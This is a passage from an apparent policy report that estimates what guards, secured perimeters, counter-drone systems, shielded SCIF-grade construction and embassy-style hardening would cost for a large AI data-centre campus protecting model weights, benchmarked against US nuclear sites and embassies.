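The sites with weapons-usable material must cost much more. If Sandia and Kansas City each cost as much as Livermore, which is probably an overestimate for Kansas City, the other five sites would account for nearly $1 billion, or about $200 million each, including some central programmes.

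An AI campus resembles Livermore when the threat is covert theft, which armed guards do little to stop. An armed attack is closer to the problem at Pantex or Y-12, where guards have to stop intruders before they reach the material, because an attacker who gets inside could do terrible harm on the spot. A saboteur who reaches a cooling plant has also done most of what he came to do. But the harm would be far smaller, since a wrecked cooling plant would take money and time to repair, and a government would not pay as much to protect it as it pays to protect a warhead.

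So Livermore looks like the better benchmark for the annual cost, with $200 million as a high case for an owner who takes armed sabotage very seriously.

### Guard forces at nuclear power plants

Commercial nuclear power plants are closer to an AI campus in another way, because private companies own them and pay for the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, requires at least ten armed responders available on site at all times. It also runs mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

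Keeping ten responders on duty around the clock takes about 50 officers, who would cost $15 million a year at the weapons-site price. Private wages may well be lower, but real forces are also larger than this minimum because gates, patrols and alarm stations need staff too. An AI campus has more to cover than a typical plant, with eight to ten large buildings and miles of fence, and a response team has to be close enough to arrive in time. Two teams of ten would cost $30 million a year at the weapons-site price, excluding gate staff.

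The commission's rules require nuclear plant owners to guard against a capable armed group, but explicitly excuse them from defending against an attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The government is responsible for dealing with other states. If it took the same view of AI campuses, an owner would pay for a force like a nuclear plant's and leave the rest to the armed forces and the FBI.

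That division is less clear for a covert operation. A foreign state could send a small team that looks exactly like a criminal gang. The nuclear rule limits what the owner must pay for, but the guards on duty would still face that team before the army arrived, whoever was formally responsible.

### What a secured perimeter costs

A Perimeter Intrusion Detection and Assessment System surrounds the most sensitive part of a US nuclear site with fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. The sensors set off an alarm when they detect a possible intruder, the cameras let an operator check the alarm, and the barriers slow the intruder while guards respond. The system has separate sectors so that operators know where an alarm came from.

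Y-12, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began work on a smaller security perimeter in April 2021 and finished major construction in February 2026. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* gives the cost as $260 million. The contractor built an entry facility for staff and six new sectors of perimeter, and refurbished three old ones. The project was meant to shrink the high-security area by nearly half. NNSA (2026) puts the reduction at about 70 acres, which would leave roughly 80 acres inside.

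The price was $160 million when construction began, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Reducing Top-Security Footprint Around Y-12* (2021), so it rose by more than 60%. Any estimate based on the planned price of a nuclear security project should allow for a similar increase.

NNSA has not published a length for the new fence, so the cost per mile takes some guessing. Another security upgrade at Y-12 helps a little. The Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, reports that a set of replacement projects at the plant, which tie in with the new perimeter, had an expected cost of $100 million. A protected area of 80 acres would have a boundary of 1.25 miles if it were a circle and about 1.8 miles if it were a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. If the two programmes between them renewed the entire boundary, the cost was:

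$$\frac{\$260\ \text{million} + \$100\ \text{million}}{1.25\ \text{to}\ 1.8\ \text{miles}} \approx \$200\ \text{million to}\ \$290\ \text{million per mile}$$

Most of this high price is clearly for things other than the fence. Besides the entry facility, NNSA's 2022 environmental review, *NEPA 4834, rev 4, West End Protected Area Reduction (WEPAR) Project*, lists demolition of the old fencing, camera towers and guard post, security upgrades to buildings that would be outside the new perimeter, temporary trailers for subcontractors, and changes to sewers under the route. The builders also had to do this at a working weapons plant without leaving a gap in its defences.

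At the Y-12 rate, five miles of secured perimeter for the reference campus would cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion, or about $130 million to $190 million a year with the recovery factor for buildings. That is better treated as a ceiling than a forecast, because a developer on open land can lay the sewers before the fence and has no old towers to demolish. At a quarter of the Y-12 rate, the same five miles would cost $250 million to $360 million. Enclosing only the buildings and plant would cut the cost further; a square of 250 acres has a perimeter of 2.5 miles.

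The Y-12 project also shows how a secured perimeter raises the cost of work inside it. NNSA projects savings of $300 million to $500 million, or about $4 million to $7 million an acre, because demolition crews working on the 70 acres outside the new line will no longer need security clearances. An AI campus would not save this much, because the Y-12 buildings are old and contaminated, but work inside its protected area would also be slow and expensive. A campus that is still growing needs many electricians, pipefitters and crane operators, and an owner who encloses the whole site on the first day pays more for their work on every later building. It is much cheaper to leave the construction zone outside the fence and move the fence when a building is ready.

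### Drones

The Defense Nuclear Security budget includes counter-drone spending under physical security systems and has no separate line for it. The Department of Energy says it is investing substantially in new counter-drone equipment and in upgrades to what it already has. It tests candidate equipment on a dedicated range at Idaho National Laboratory. Physical security systems of every kind average $31 million a year per main site, so ordinary yearly counter-drone spending at a typical site must be well below that.

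The transport office does budget separately for this, and plans to spend $109 million between 2027 and 2031 on what it calls a Counter Uncrewed Vehicle Platform. Spending starts at $10 million in 2027 and peaks at nearly $39 million in 2030. The Department does not say how many units this would buy. A rough allowance for one large campus would be $100 million over several years, in line with the government's spending on its warhead convoys. Operators and training would cost extra.

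That sort of equipment is useful against a small drone that photographs a site, drops a listening device on a roof or carries a small explosive. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate bill would require NNSA to brief lawmakers every quarter on drone incursions around nuclear weapons facilities, and House appropriators have asked for a briefing on the agency's ability to counter them.

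Guards and fences could not have stopped the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Stopping them would have required air defence, with radar covering the surrounding region and interceptors ready to launch, which governments reserve for themselves.

A private owner can still reduce the damage. Spare transformers and chillers, placed well apart, shorten the interruption if one is hit, and a thicker roof or a net may absorb a small warhead. These are construction costs, and an operator might accept some of them anyway to protect against fires and equipment failures. They can't be estimated from the budgets of the nuclear sites.

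### Powers that money does not buy

Most protective force officers work for contractors. An AI company could hire the same firm and get the same people, but they would have fewer legal powers and so could not provide the same protection.

Federal law lets the Department of Energy authorise its contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests. Its regulations also allow them, as a last resort, to use deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material. Guards at a private campus work under state law, and in most states they may shoot to prevent death or serious injury but not merely to protect property. In those states, a guard could not shoot a thief who was carrying a drive full of model weights to his car and threatening nobody, even if the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

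Federal law also bars private buyers from owning machine guns made after May 1986, so most private guards can carry nothing heavier than semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Congress lets nuclear power plants apply for heavier weapons for their guards, but it has made no such exception for data centres.

Private guards are most restricted in what they can do about drones. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so bringing one down can be a federal crime, and private use of radio jammers is illegal. A company may watch a drone with radar and cameras and call the authorities, but even federal forces need specific permission to do more. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate bill would amend the law on counter-drone measures at nuclear sites to cover some activities of the transport office, whose armed federal agents escort nuclear warheads. If those agents need Congress to clarify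 their powers, private guards are unlikely to be allowed to jam drones soon.

The gap in guards' powers affects the budget because the owner has to make up for a missing power some other way, usually by delaying intruders. If guards may not shoot a fleeing thief, the building needs a locked vestibule to keep the thief from getting out. If the only people allowed to defeat an armed assault are an hour away, the walls and doors have to hold for an hour. So an AI campus might reasonably spend less than Livermore on officers and more on its buildings.

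### Paying a share of federal protection

A company could also try to house its computers at a site the government already guards. The weapons laboratories do a good deal of work for other agencies and for companies, and the Department of Energy has an established way of charging these customers for security. Each customer pays a share of the site's base security programme as part of the full cost of its work, and pays directly for any unusual needs, such as dedicated guards for a long project.

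The table gives the amounts the Department expects to recover, in millions of dollars. The middle column, on weapons-usable material, follows the division of sites above. The Department's list does not include Savannah River.

| Site | Large stock of weapons-usable material | Recovered in 2025 | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | No | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Lawrence Livermore | No | 11.0 | 12.5 |
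| Los Alamos | Yes | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Kansas City | No | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Y-12 | Yes | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Nevada | Yes | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Pantex | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 48.7 | 52.6 |

The 2027 total is only 4% of the Defense Nuclear Security request, and half of it comes from Sandia. The arrangement is cheap for outside customers because they mostly use the laboratories that have no large stock of plutonium or uranium, where they share a guard force the government would need anyway.

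A gigawatt campus would strain this arrangement. Livermore's outside customers together pay $12.5 million, which would cover eight continuous posts at the weapons-site price. An AI company with ten large buildings on a federal site would need far more posts, and most of the guards would be there for its benefit alone. Under the Department's principle, the company would pay for those guards directly, at about $313,000 an officer. It would save little on wages, but its officers could have federal powers if the government agreed that protecting a privately owned model justified them.

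The Department has begun offering land at some of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private AI data centres. The cost-recovery rules cover work that a laboratory does for a customer, so a developer leasing land would need a separate agreement. A developer also wouldn't get a weapons plant's protection just by leasing land near it. Y-12 has just spent five years and $260 million moving its high-security fence inwards, and a tenant at Oak Ridge would start outside that fence.

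## What classified building space costs

Guards and fences don't protect against a transmitter hidden in a wall or the faint signals that computers give off, so the building itself has to. The closest thing to a public price list for such construction is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a worksheet that military planners used to budget for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings accredited for the most sensitive US intelligence.

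It is a tool for early budgets, and the Corps expected planners to replace its result with a detailed estimate once they had a security plan and had consulted the official who would accredit the space. An estimate for a campus that nobody has designed can hardly be more precise than an early budget figure.

### The Corps of Engineers' cost model

The planner starts with the price per square foot of an ordinary military office building, adjusted for the project's location, size and date. Five choices about the SCIF follow. Each has one cost factor for construction and another for security labour, and both are fractions of the office price. The planner adds up the factors and multiplies:

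$$\text{extra cost per square foot} = \text{office price} \times (\text{construction factors} + \text{security labour factors})$$

The table gives the factors for projects in the United States. Building abroad raises the last two steps, mostly through security labour.

| Step | Choice | Construction | Security labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size, in square feet | Small (up to 5,000) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
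| | Medium (5,000 to 50,000) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | Large (50,000 and above) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2. Risk rating | Category I (critical or high threat, or a highly vulnerable building) | 0 | 0.90 |
| | Category II (high threat, low vulnerability) | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Category III (low or medium threat) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3. Shielding | Needed | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| | Not needed | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4. Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
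| 5. Labour supply | United States | 0.10 | 0 |

Small SCIFs cost more per square foot than large ones, presumably because a vault door or an alarm panel costs about the same whether it serves five people or five hundred. The cost per square foot stops falling once a SCIF reaches 50,000 square feet.

The risk rating changes only the labour, by setting how much of the building work a security team observes, which is 25% in Category I, 12.5% in Category II and 9% in Category III. Shielding is the most expensive choice on the list. Space that doesn't need shielding still has a construction factor of 0.30, because every SCIF needs sound insulation.

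The Corps's worked example is a brigade headquarters of 43,400 square feet in the United States, with a SCIF of 7,500 square feet inside it. The SCIF is in the lowest risk category and has no shielding. Its construction factors are 0.40 for size, 0.30 for sound insulation and 0.10 for labour supply, which makes 0.80. Its security labour factors are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, which makes 0.90. With an office price of $252.40 per square foot, the extra costs are:

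$$\$252.40 \times 0.80 = \$201.92 \text{ for construction}$$

$$\$252.40 \times 0.90 = \$227.16 \text{ for security labour}$$

The SCIF adds $3.2 million, or $429 per square foot of SCIF, to the $7.0 million cost of the headquarters. It takes up 17% of the floor space and raises the price of the building by 46%. More than half of the increase pays for security during construction, and the rest pays for better walls and doors.

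An AI campus would be in the largest size band. The next table shows the calculations for the cheapest and most expensive US cases in that band. Each cell lists the construction factor first and the security labour factor second.

| Step | Lowest risk, no shielding | Highest risk, shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.30 + 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.20 |
| Risk rating | 0 + 0.50 | 0 + 0.90 |
| Shielding | 0.30 + 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.20 |
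| Location | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Labour supply | 0.10 + 0 | 0.10 + 0 |
| Sum | 0.70 + 0.80 | 1.40 + 1.30 |
| Total cost, including the ordinary office | 2.5 times the office price | 3.7 times the office price |

Shielding accounts for 0.80 of the 1.20 difference between the two cases, and the risk rating accounts for the other 0.40. A campus that followed the SL5 draft would be close to the expensive case, because the draft requires shielding and assumes a very capable adversary.

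### Watching the builders

The work that security staff do helps explain their high price. Strangers and open walls make a building site a good place to plant a device. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, describes construction surveillance technicians, who check that the builders follow the design and the security plan. They are US citizens with Top Secret clearances, construction experience and special training in ICD 705. After inspection or approval, everything that will go inside the SCIF, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", has to wait in a secure store.

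The construction site also needs protection. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by designers at the engineering firm AECOM, lists fences, cameras and alarms around the site, and vetting and badges for the workers.

Rules about who may do the building work also affect the price, though accounts of them differ. Plante Moran, an accounting and advisory firm, tells its clients that everyone on the job must be a US citizen. But NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, heard in March that the government had considered a citizens-only rule, which implies that the present rules also admit "US persons", including permanent residents. The difference could matter a good deal on a campus that needs thousands of electricians and pipefitters at once.

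A private owner who does not want government accreditation could save money by skipping some of this. That would be risky against a foreign intelligence service, because a device sealed into a wall or air handler may stay there for the life of the building.

### Today's prices

The Corps's guidance expired on 1 October 2014, and nothing seems to have replaced it. The Department of Defense's current design manual, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), has no cost model. It requires staff from the Corps's Protective Design Center, which handled questions about the 2012 worksheet, to join the team for every SCIF that the Corps completes. Those staff may now estimate costs case by case.

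The office price is easier to update. A military planner would use the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026), which covers unit costs for military construction and the factors for adjusting them, but a round number is enough for the reference campus. If prices have risen by 3.5% a year since 2012, the $252.40 in the Corps's example is now just over $400.

That is probably too high for a campus, because the $252.40 price was for a building of only 7,500 square feet. The headquarters in the same example cost $161 per square foot, which would now be about $260. The table shows the two large cases at both prices.

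| Office price per square foot | Lowest risk, no shielding | Highest risk, shielded |
|---|---|---|
| $260 | $650 in total, $390 of it extra | $960 in total, $700 of it extra |
| $400 | $1,000 in total, $600 of it extra | $1,480 in total, $1,080 of it extra |

Market prices give a rough check. Plante Moran puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development, a magazine about business locations, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 in *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025). Bisnow, a property news site, reports in *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* that the cost frequently exceeds $500. Fisher (2026), a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, says only that compliant space costs several times as much as a traditional office, in *Modernizing the Secure Area*.

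These figures come from people who advise on secure space, run it or write for the property trade, and none lists the projects behind the numbers. The figures match the $260 row better than the $400 row, but market prices may leave out some costs the Corps counted. Bisnow notes that builders can put a SCIF into most modern office buildings, so the $500 may cover only fitting out an existing floor. If so, the market figures should be compared with the extra cost alone, and their range overlaps both rows.

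The calculations below use $400, which is more likely to overstate the cost of hardening than to understate it.

### What changed in ICD 705 in 2025

Writing about SCIFs since 2025 often conflates an order about old buildings with a technical standard that the government had still not issued by the spring of 2026, and describes the two as a new and much stricter ICD 705.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which is responsible for the directive, issued the order on 15 January 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, it ended reaccreditation of SCIFs under older standards. It also set deadlines of the end of 2025 for listing the upgrades each SCIF needed and the end of 2028 for finishing them.

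*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes the largest update to the standard in 15 years, which includes radio-frequency shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. Its list of measures to contain emissions also includes shielded cables, filters on power lines and honeycomb steel panels on all sides. The lawyers expect many, if not most, existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), by the builder DAVIS Construction, gives the new requirement as at least 40 decibels of attenuation between 10 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, with a compulsory third-party test.

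These may be fair descriptions of what the government intends. But the directive itself, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), still has its original text, apart from a technical amendment about which office is responsible. The construction rules are in a separate document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). That version, 1.5.1, changed only a chapter about space for foreign partners. Contractors at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting were still waiting for a revised standard.

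The security centre then dropped the timetable as well. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property adviser Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the centre withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on 4 May 2026. Contractors had built those plans around the 2028 date. Version 1.5.1 remains in force and a revision is on the way. Fisher, writing in July 2026, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline.

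Not every SCIF has to be shielded yet, but the unshielded case in the Corps's worksheet is becoming less realistic. Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs, says the US Navy has required shielding material in all its new and renovated SCIFs since July 2023. At the NISPPAC meeting, a contractor complained that a risk tool under development seemed to rate everything as high risk, which would mean shielding nearly everywhere. Shielding adds 80% of the office price, or $320 per square foot if office space costs $400 per square foot.

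Some who pay for shielding doubt it is worth the money. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, argue that agencies follow the rules without asking whether anyone is likely to exploit a given weakness. They put the cost of the resulting upgrades at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions. The contractor at the NISPPAC meeting thought senior security managers with a spare million dollars would spend it on insider threats, computer security and supply chains before emissions. Both sources have an interest in cheaper rules, but their argument also applies to an AI company. Terabytes of model weights would leak very slowly through stray radio signals, although a password or encryption key is tiny and might be enough to get the weights some other way.

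New construction has an advantage over retrofitting, whatever the final rules are. Stolley and colleagues warn that a retrofit can cost more than a complete rebuild, and that nobody can use the space during the work. The same would be true of a computer hall. An owner who might want shielding later could leave room for it in the original design.

### Applying office factors to a data centre

The Corps's factors are relative to the price of an office, so "2.5 to 3.7 times" is not a general multiplier for secure buildings. Applying it to the reference campus's $12 billion facility cost would give an extra cost of $18 billion ($12 billion × 1.5) to $32 billion ($12 billion × 2.7). Including the servers in the base would raise the extra cost to as much as $103 billion.

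Those results are far too high because most of the $12 billion pays for electrical and cooling plant, while the extra cost of walls, doors and shielding depends mainly on how much space they enclose:

| Method | 400,000 square feet (computer halls, tightly packed) | 5 million square feet (all buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Office price of $400 × 1.5 × floor area | $0.24 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Office price of $400 × 2.7 × floor area | $0.43 billion | $5.4 billion |
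| Mistaken: facility cost × 1.5 | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Mistaken: facility cost × 2.7 | $32 billion | $32 billion |

The mistake makes the estimate six times too high if the owner hardens all the buildings, and 75 times too high if the owner hardens only the halls. The factor of six is the ratio of the reference campus's cost, $2,400 per square foot of building, to the office's cost of $400 per square foot.

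The Corps avoided a smaller version of the same error in its own example by applying the factors only to the 7,500 square feet of SCIF and leaving the other 35,900 square feet of the headquarters at the ordinary price. Applying the factors to the whole building would have added $18.6 million instead of $3.2 million.

Even with the right method, the estimate for all the buildings is $3.0 billion to $5.4 billion, or 25 to 45% of the facility cost. There are good reasons to think this is too high. One is that the Corps's size bands stop at 50,000 square feet, while a building on the reference campus would have around 500,000. A square, single-storey building with 20-foot walls has 0.36 square feet of wall per square foot of floor at 50,000 square feet, but only 0.11 at 500,000. Walls, doors and alarms should therefore cost less per square foot of floor than the largest size band suggests.

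Greater size saves much less on shielding, because shielding has to cover the floor and ceiling as well as the walls. The shielded surface falls only from 2.36 to 2.11 square feet per square foot of floor.

Security labour is the other part that looks too high. At an office price of $400 per square foot, the Corps's labour factors come to $320 to $520 per square foot, or $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion for 5 million square feet. If a cleared technician costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 2,100 to 3,500 technicians for three years, or roughly one to watch each builder on a site with 3,000 builders.

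The worksheet's observation levels suggest a much smaller team, possibly 9 to 25 technicians for every 100 builders, although the Corps does not explain the levels and other readings are possible. On this reading, the site would need 270 to 750 technicians, who would cost $200 million to $560 million over three years. With these labour figures and the Corps's construction factors, hardening all the buildings would cost about $1.6 billion to $3.4 billion.

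The construction part of that, $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion, is still more than the $1.1 billion that the whole campus's shell and architectural work would cost without hardening. A premium of well over 100% on the walls, roofs and floors is possible for shielded space, but it seems high for warehouse-like halls, which have far fewer partitions and small rooms than an office.

### What could cost more in a computer hall

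Some items could cost more than the Corps's factors allow, mainly because so much power has to cross the boundary. An office might draw 10 watts per square foot. The reference campus draws 200 averaged over all its buildings, and 2,500 in tightly packed halls. Cables can carry signals out of a shielded room, so each one needs a filter where it enters.

At 480 volts, a common supply voltage in large US buildings, a three-phase load of 1 gigawatt draws about 1.2 million amperes in each phase. That load would need about 3,600 filters rated at 1,000 amperes each. At an assumed $20,000 per filter, they would cost $72 million, and a second set for backup feeds would double that. If suitable filters exist, an owner could instead bring the power in at 34,500 volts, which cuts the current by a factor of about 70. The transformers and the people who service them would then be inside the secure boundary.

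Passing cooling pipes through the shield appears to add little to the cost, at least for halls cooled by liquid. Carrying away a gigawatt of heat takes 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. About 80 pipes two feet across, counting both directions, could carry that flow at 2 metres a second. Sealing and bonding each pipe to the shield at an assumed $100,000 would cost $8 million. A design with many separate halls would need more and smaller pipes, but the cost would have to rise enormously to matter.

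Air is harder to let in, because it has to pass through metal honeycomb with cells too narrow for radio waves. At 10 gigahertz a wave is 3 centimetres long, so the cells have to be less than about 1.5 centimetres wide, and in practice they are narrower still. The honeycomb resists airflow, so the building needs more vent area or stronger fans. Halls cooled mainly by air would need a lot of honeycomb. Data links are easy, because glass fibre does not conduct electricity and can pass through a thin metal tube.

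Adding up parts like this usually misses some costs, such as extra room for filters, rerouting pipes, or finding a bad seam after a failed test, so a percentage allowance is safer. Electrical and mechanical work makes up 81% of the construction cost, or about $9.7 billion on the reference campus. If the secure boundary raised the cost of all that work by 5%, it would add nearly $500 million, and a 10% increase would add nearly $1 billion. Either figure is more than the Corps's factors would give for the walls of tightly packed halls.

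The SL5 draft's shielded racks are harder to price because office construction prices include nothing comparable. The 40 decibels of shielding that DAVIS Construction describes for a room would cut a signal's power by a factor of 10,000. The draft specifies 100 decibels at the rack, which would cut the power by a further factor of a million, and its range starts at 1 kilohertz rather than 10. Low frequencies are hard to block. At 1 kilohertz a magnetic field penetrates about 2 millimetres into copper, so foil barely weakens it, and the rack may need thick steel and very good door seals.

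With 8,000 racks on the campus, every $50,000 of shielding per rack would add $400 million, or only 1.5% of the price of the servers and networking.

The owner might also save on sound insulation in a computer hall. The Corps's factor of 0.30 for sound insulation adds $120 per square foot to an office price of $400. If the task force dropped that requirement for computer halls, the owner would save as much as $600 million over 5 million square feet.

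### A classified data centre as a check

The best-known data centre built for an intelligence agency is the National Security Agency's Utah Data Center, which the Corps supervised and which opened in about 2014. It is widely reported to have cost about $1.5 billion, excluding the computers. The site has 65 megawatts of power and at least 1 million square feet of buildings, of which only about 100,000 square feet is computer halls.

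The Utah site's cost works out at $23 million per megawatt before adjusting for inflation, nearly twice the reference campus's $12 million. Per square foot, it is no more than $1,500, well below the campus's $2,400. The Utah site is more expensive per megawatt but less expensive per square foot because it has a lot of office and support space relative to its power supply. It is also much smaller than a gigawatt campus, and a government agency may have paid for more backup equipment than an AI company would want.

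The Corps's factors can be checked against the $1.5 billion total. At the 2012 office price of $252.40 per square foot, they would add $380 million to $680 million for 1 million square feet of SCIF. Subtracting that from the total leaves $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for an ordinary data centre of the same size, or $13 million to $17 million per megawatt, which is believable for a site with so much support space.

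Multiplying the whole facility cost is a mistake, but it also gives a believable answer. If secrecy had multiplied the whole cost by 2.5, the Utah data centre would have cost $600 million without it, or $9 million per megawatt, a plausible price for a commercial builder at the time. The Utah total therefore can't show which method is right. The case against multiplying the whole cost depends on what the factors cover, and none of the five steps in the Corps's worksheet relates to generators, transformers or chillers.

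## What secure embassies cost

A US embassy has to survive a bomb in the street and keep out spies, who may work for the host country. The price of building one should therefore be a useful upper check on the cost of hardened space.

### The programme and its standards

On 7 August 1998, terrorists bombed the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing more than 220 people. The State Department concluded that more than 180 of its posts needed new buildings, and in 1999 it began the Capital Security Construction Program to build them. The best cost figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

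GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2001) reports that the law requires 100 feet between the outer wall of a new embassy and the perimeter wall or fence. A blast weakens quickly with distance, so a wider gap reduces how thick the building's walls need to be. In Luanda, Angola, the State Department proposed a gap of only 65 feet, with stronger walls and windows to compensate, and met resistance in Congress. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2006) reports that the finished embassy cost $51.7 million, 32% more than planned, partly because of design changes made for security.

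A typical compound covers about ten acres. Its fence resists ramming and climbing, and people and vehicles enter through separate control buildings. The offices have thick reinforced-concrete floors and roofs instead of a commercial building's light steel frame. Architectural Record's *New Standards Shape a Series of New Embassies and Consulates* adds that all staff must work in one compound wherever possible, and that Marine guards live there.

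The doors and windows have to resist bullets and forced entry. Few firms make them, and delivery took so long that the department began buying them for its contractors in 2005. An AI company ordering hundreds of shielded doors could easily face similar delays.

Before construction starts, the State Department has to certify to Congress that the design protects classified information from spying. Americans with security clearances then build the classified areas or supervise the work.

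### Totals and averages

By the end of fiscal 2017 the programme had finished 77 embassies and received $24.2 billion, according to GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018). GAO's *Embassy Management* (2024) puts the total at 99 embassies and about $40 billion by fiscal 2024. (Both counts include consulates.) Simple division gives:

$$\frac{\$24.2\ \text{billion}}{77} \approx \$314\ \text{million} \qquad \frac{\$40\ \text{billion}}{99} \approx \$404\ \text{million}$$

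Neither average shows what a single embassy costs. The 2017 total also includes work on 21 unfinished embassies and the cost of 28 annexes and converted buildings, and it combines 19 years of spending without adjusting for inflation. Costs also vary widely between embassies: Kabul, Mexico City and Beirut cost about $1 billion each, while Kampala cost $36.2 million in 2001.

Other ways of working out an average give very different answers:

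| Basis | Average per embassy |
|---|---|
| Programme funding to 2017, divided by 77 finished embassies | $314 million |
| The same funding, divided by 98 finished and unfinished embassies | $247 million |
| Programme cost to 2024, divided by 99 finished embassies | $404 million |
| Department's 2020 estimate of $58 billion for the remaining 160 | $363 million |
| Construction contracts for 22 embassies begun after 2007 and finished by 2017 | $136 million |
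| Whole project cost of 18 embassies finished by 2005 | $70 million |

The gap between $136 million and $314 million is the most useful part of the table for estimating the cost of an AI campus. A construction contract leaves out the land, some of the design, the department's own supervision, site security and much of the equipment, and an estimate based on contract prices alone would omit them too. But the gap overstates the cost of these items, because the larger figure also includes the annexes and unfinished buildings.

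The 2017 total already included much of the money for the 22 additional embassies, so the difference between the two totals ($15.8 billion, or $718 million per additional embassy) is a poor estimate of what each one cost.

### Cost per person and per square foot

The next table uses GAO's reports to calculate a cost per person for some of the early embassies. It divides each project's actual cost by the number of staff the department had planned for in 2000.

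| Post | Actual cost | Planned staff | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | $60.4 million | 278 | $217,000 |
| Kampala | $36.2 million | 96 | $377,000 |
| Zagreb | $63.3 million | 142 | $446,000 |
| Dar es Salaam | $51.9 million | 98 | $530,000 |
| Istanbul | $76.3 million | 141 | $541,000 |
| Tunis | $59.5 million | 104 | $572,000 |

The Tunis and Nairobi projects cost almost the same, but Tunis cost more than two and a half times as much per person. A compound needs a fence, gates, generators and a secure communications room whether 100 people work there or 300. Nairobi also looks cheaper than it was because its figure excludes a separate annex for the US Agency for International Development, with an estimated building cost of $36.1 million.

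The head counts are also uncertain. The department said that about 8,700 employees had moved into the first 18 new embassies, or about 480 at each, but the six posts in the table average 143. The larger number may include local staff and people without desks. At 480 people per embassy, the average cost would fall to $144,000 per person. GAO later looked at how the department counted relocated staff and found the data unreliable.

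Few sources give embassy prices per square foot. *URS Unveils New Standard Embassy Design* (2002), an article on the property news site GlobeSt, quotes an estimate of as much as $400 to $500 per square foot for a compound based on the department's standard design, compared with no more than $100 for a good office building in Washington. If prices have risen by 3.5% a year since then, the compound would now cost about $910 to $1,140 per square foot.

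As a rough check, the State Department's *OBO Program Overview and Project Forecast* (2023) gives a replacement value of $75.2 billion for 84 million square feet of property, or $895 per square foot. That property includes more than 16,000 homes, along with warehouses and older offices, so a new embassy office presumably costs more per square foot.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for security alone. The closest is a State Department estimate, reported by GAO in 2001, that an embassy costs roughly three times as much as a US commercial office building of similar size. About two-thirds of an embassy's price is therefore extra, but security accounts for only part of that, because the difference also includes the added cost of building abroad.

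### Cost growth

Prices usually rose little after the department signed a construction contract. The 22 contracts in GAO's 2018 review grew from a total of $2.80 billion to $2.99 billion, or 6.6%, and 16 of them finished no more than 10% above the original price. The Khartoum contract rose the most, by 68%, partly because the Sudanese government held up containers of building materials.

The first 18 embassies initially cost $1.25 billion, 12% less than the $1.42 billion the department had told Congress to expect. Work left out of the original projects, including annexes, Marine quarters and an unfinished floor in Abuja, later added $168 million and brought the total up to the original estimate. The first contract for a secure building can therefore understate its full cost if the owner has put off some of the work.

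Across the programme, the expected cost of an embassy roughly tripled in 15 years. In 2005 the department planned 150 embassies for $17.5 billion, or $117 million each. By 2020 it expected the remaining ones to cost $363 million each. Inflation of 3.5% a year would explain only about $80 million of the $246 million increase.

New security rules explain some of the rest. The department added taller perimeter walls, guard towers and special security rooms at dangerous posts. It also changed its policy on where Marines should live, and had to build quarters at five embassies it had just finished. An AI company that builds to version 0.1 of the SL5 draft runs a similar risk of having to add to finished buildings if the requirements change.

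Custom design may also have raised costs. In 2011 the department began replacing its standard embassy design with individual ones, and the House Oversight Committee (2017) argued that the new approach cost too much and took too long. The head of the department's buildings bureau had told the committee that the change added no cost. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2017) found that the department had set aside nearly $300 million to develop and design 16 such projects, or about $19 million each, before construction. It also found that the department had no good way to measure what it got in return.

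The owner of a campus with eight to ten similar buildings could avoid most of this by designing one hardened hall, having it reviewed once, and building it repeatedly.

Recent contracts are much more expensive. ENR's *State Dept. Awards More than $1.3B in Embassy Contracts* lists $287.6 million for a compound in Guatemala City and $138 million for an annex in Kampala. The annex contract is nearly four times what the whole Kampala embassy cost in 2001, though the buildings may differ a lot in size.

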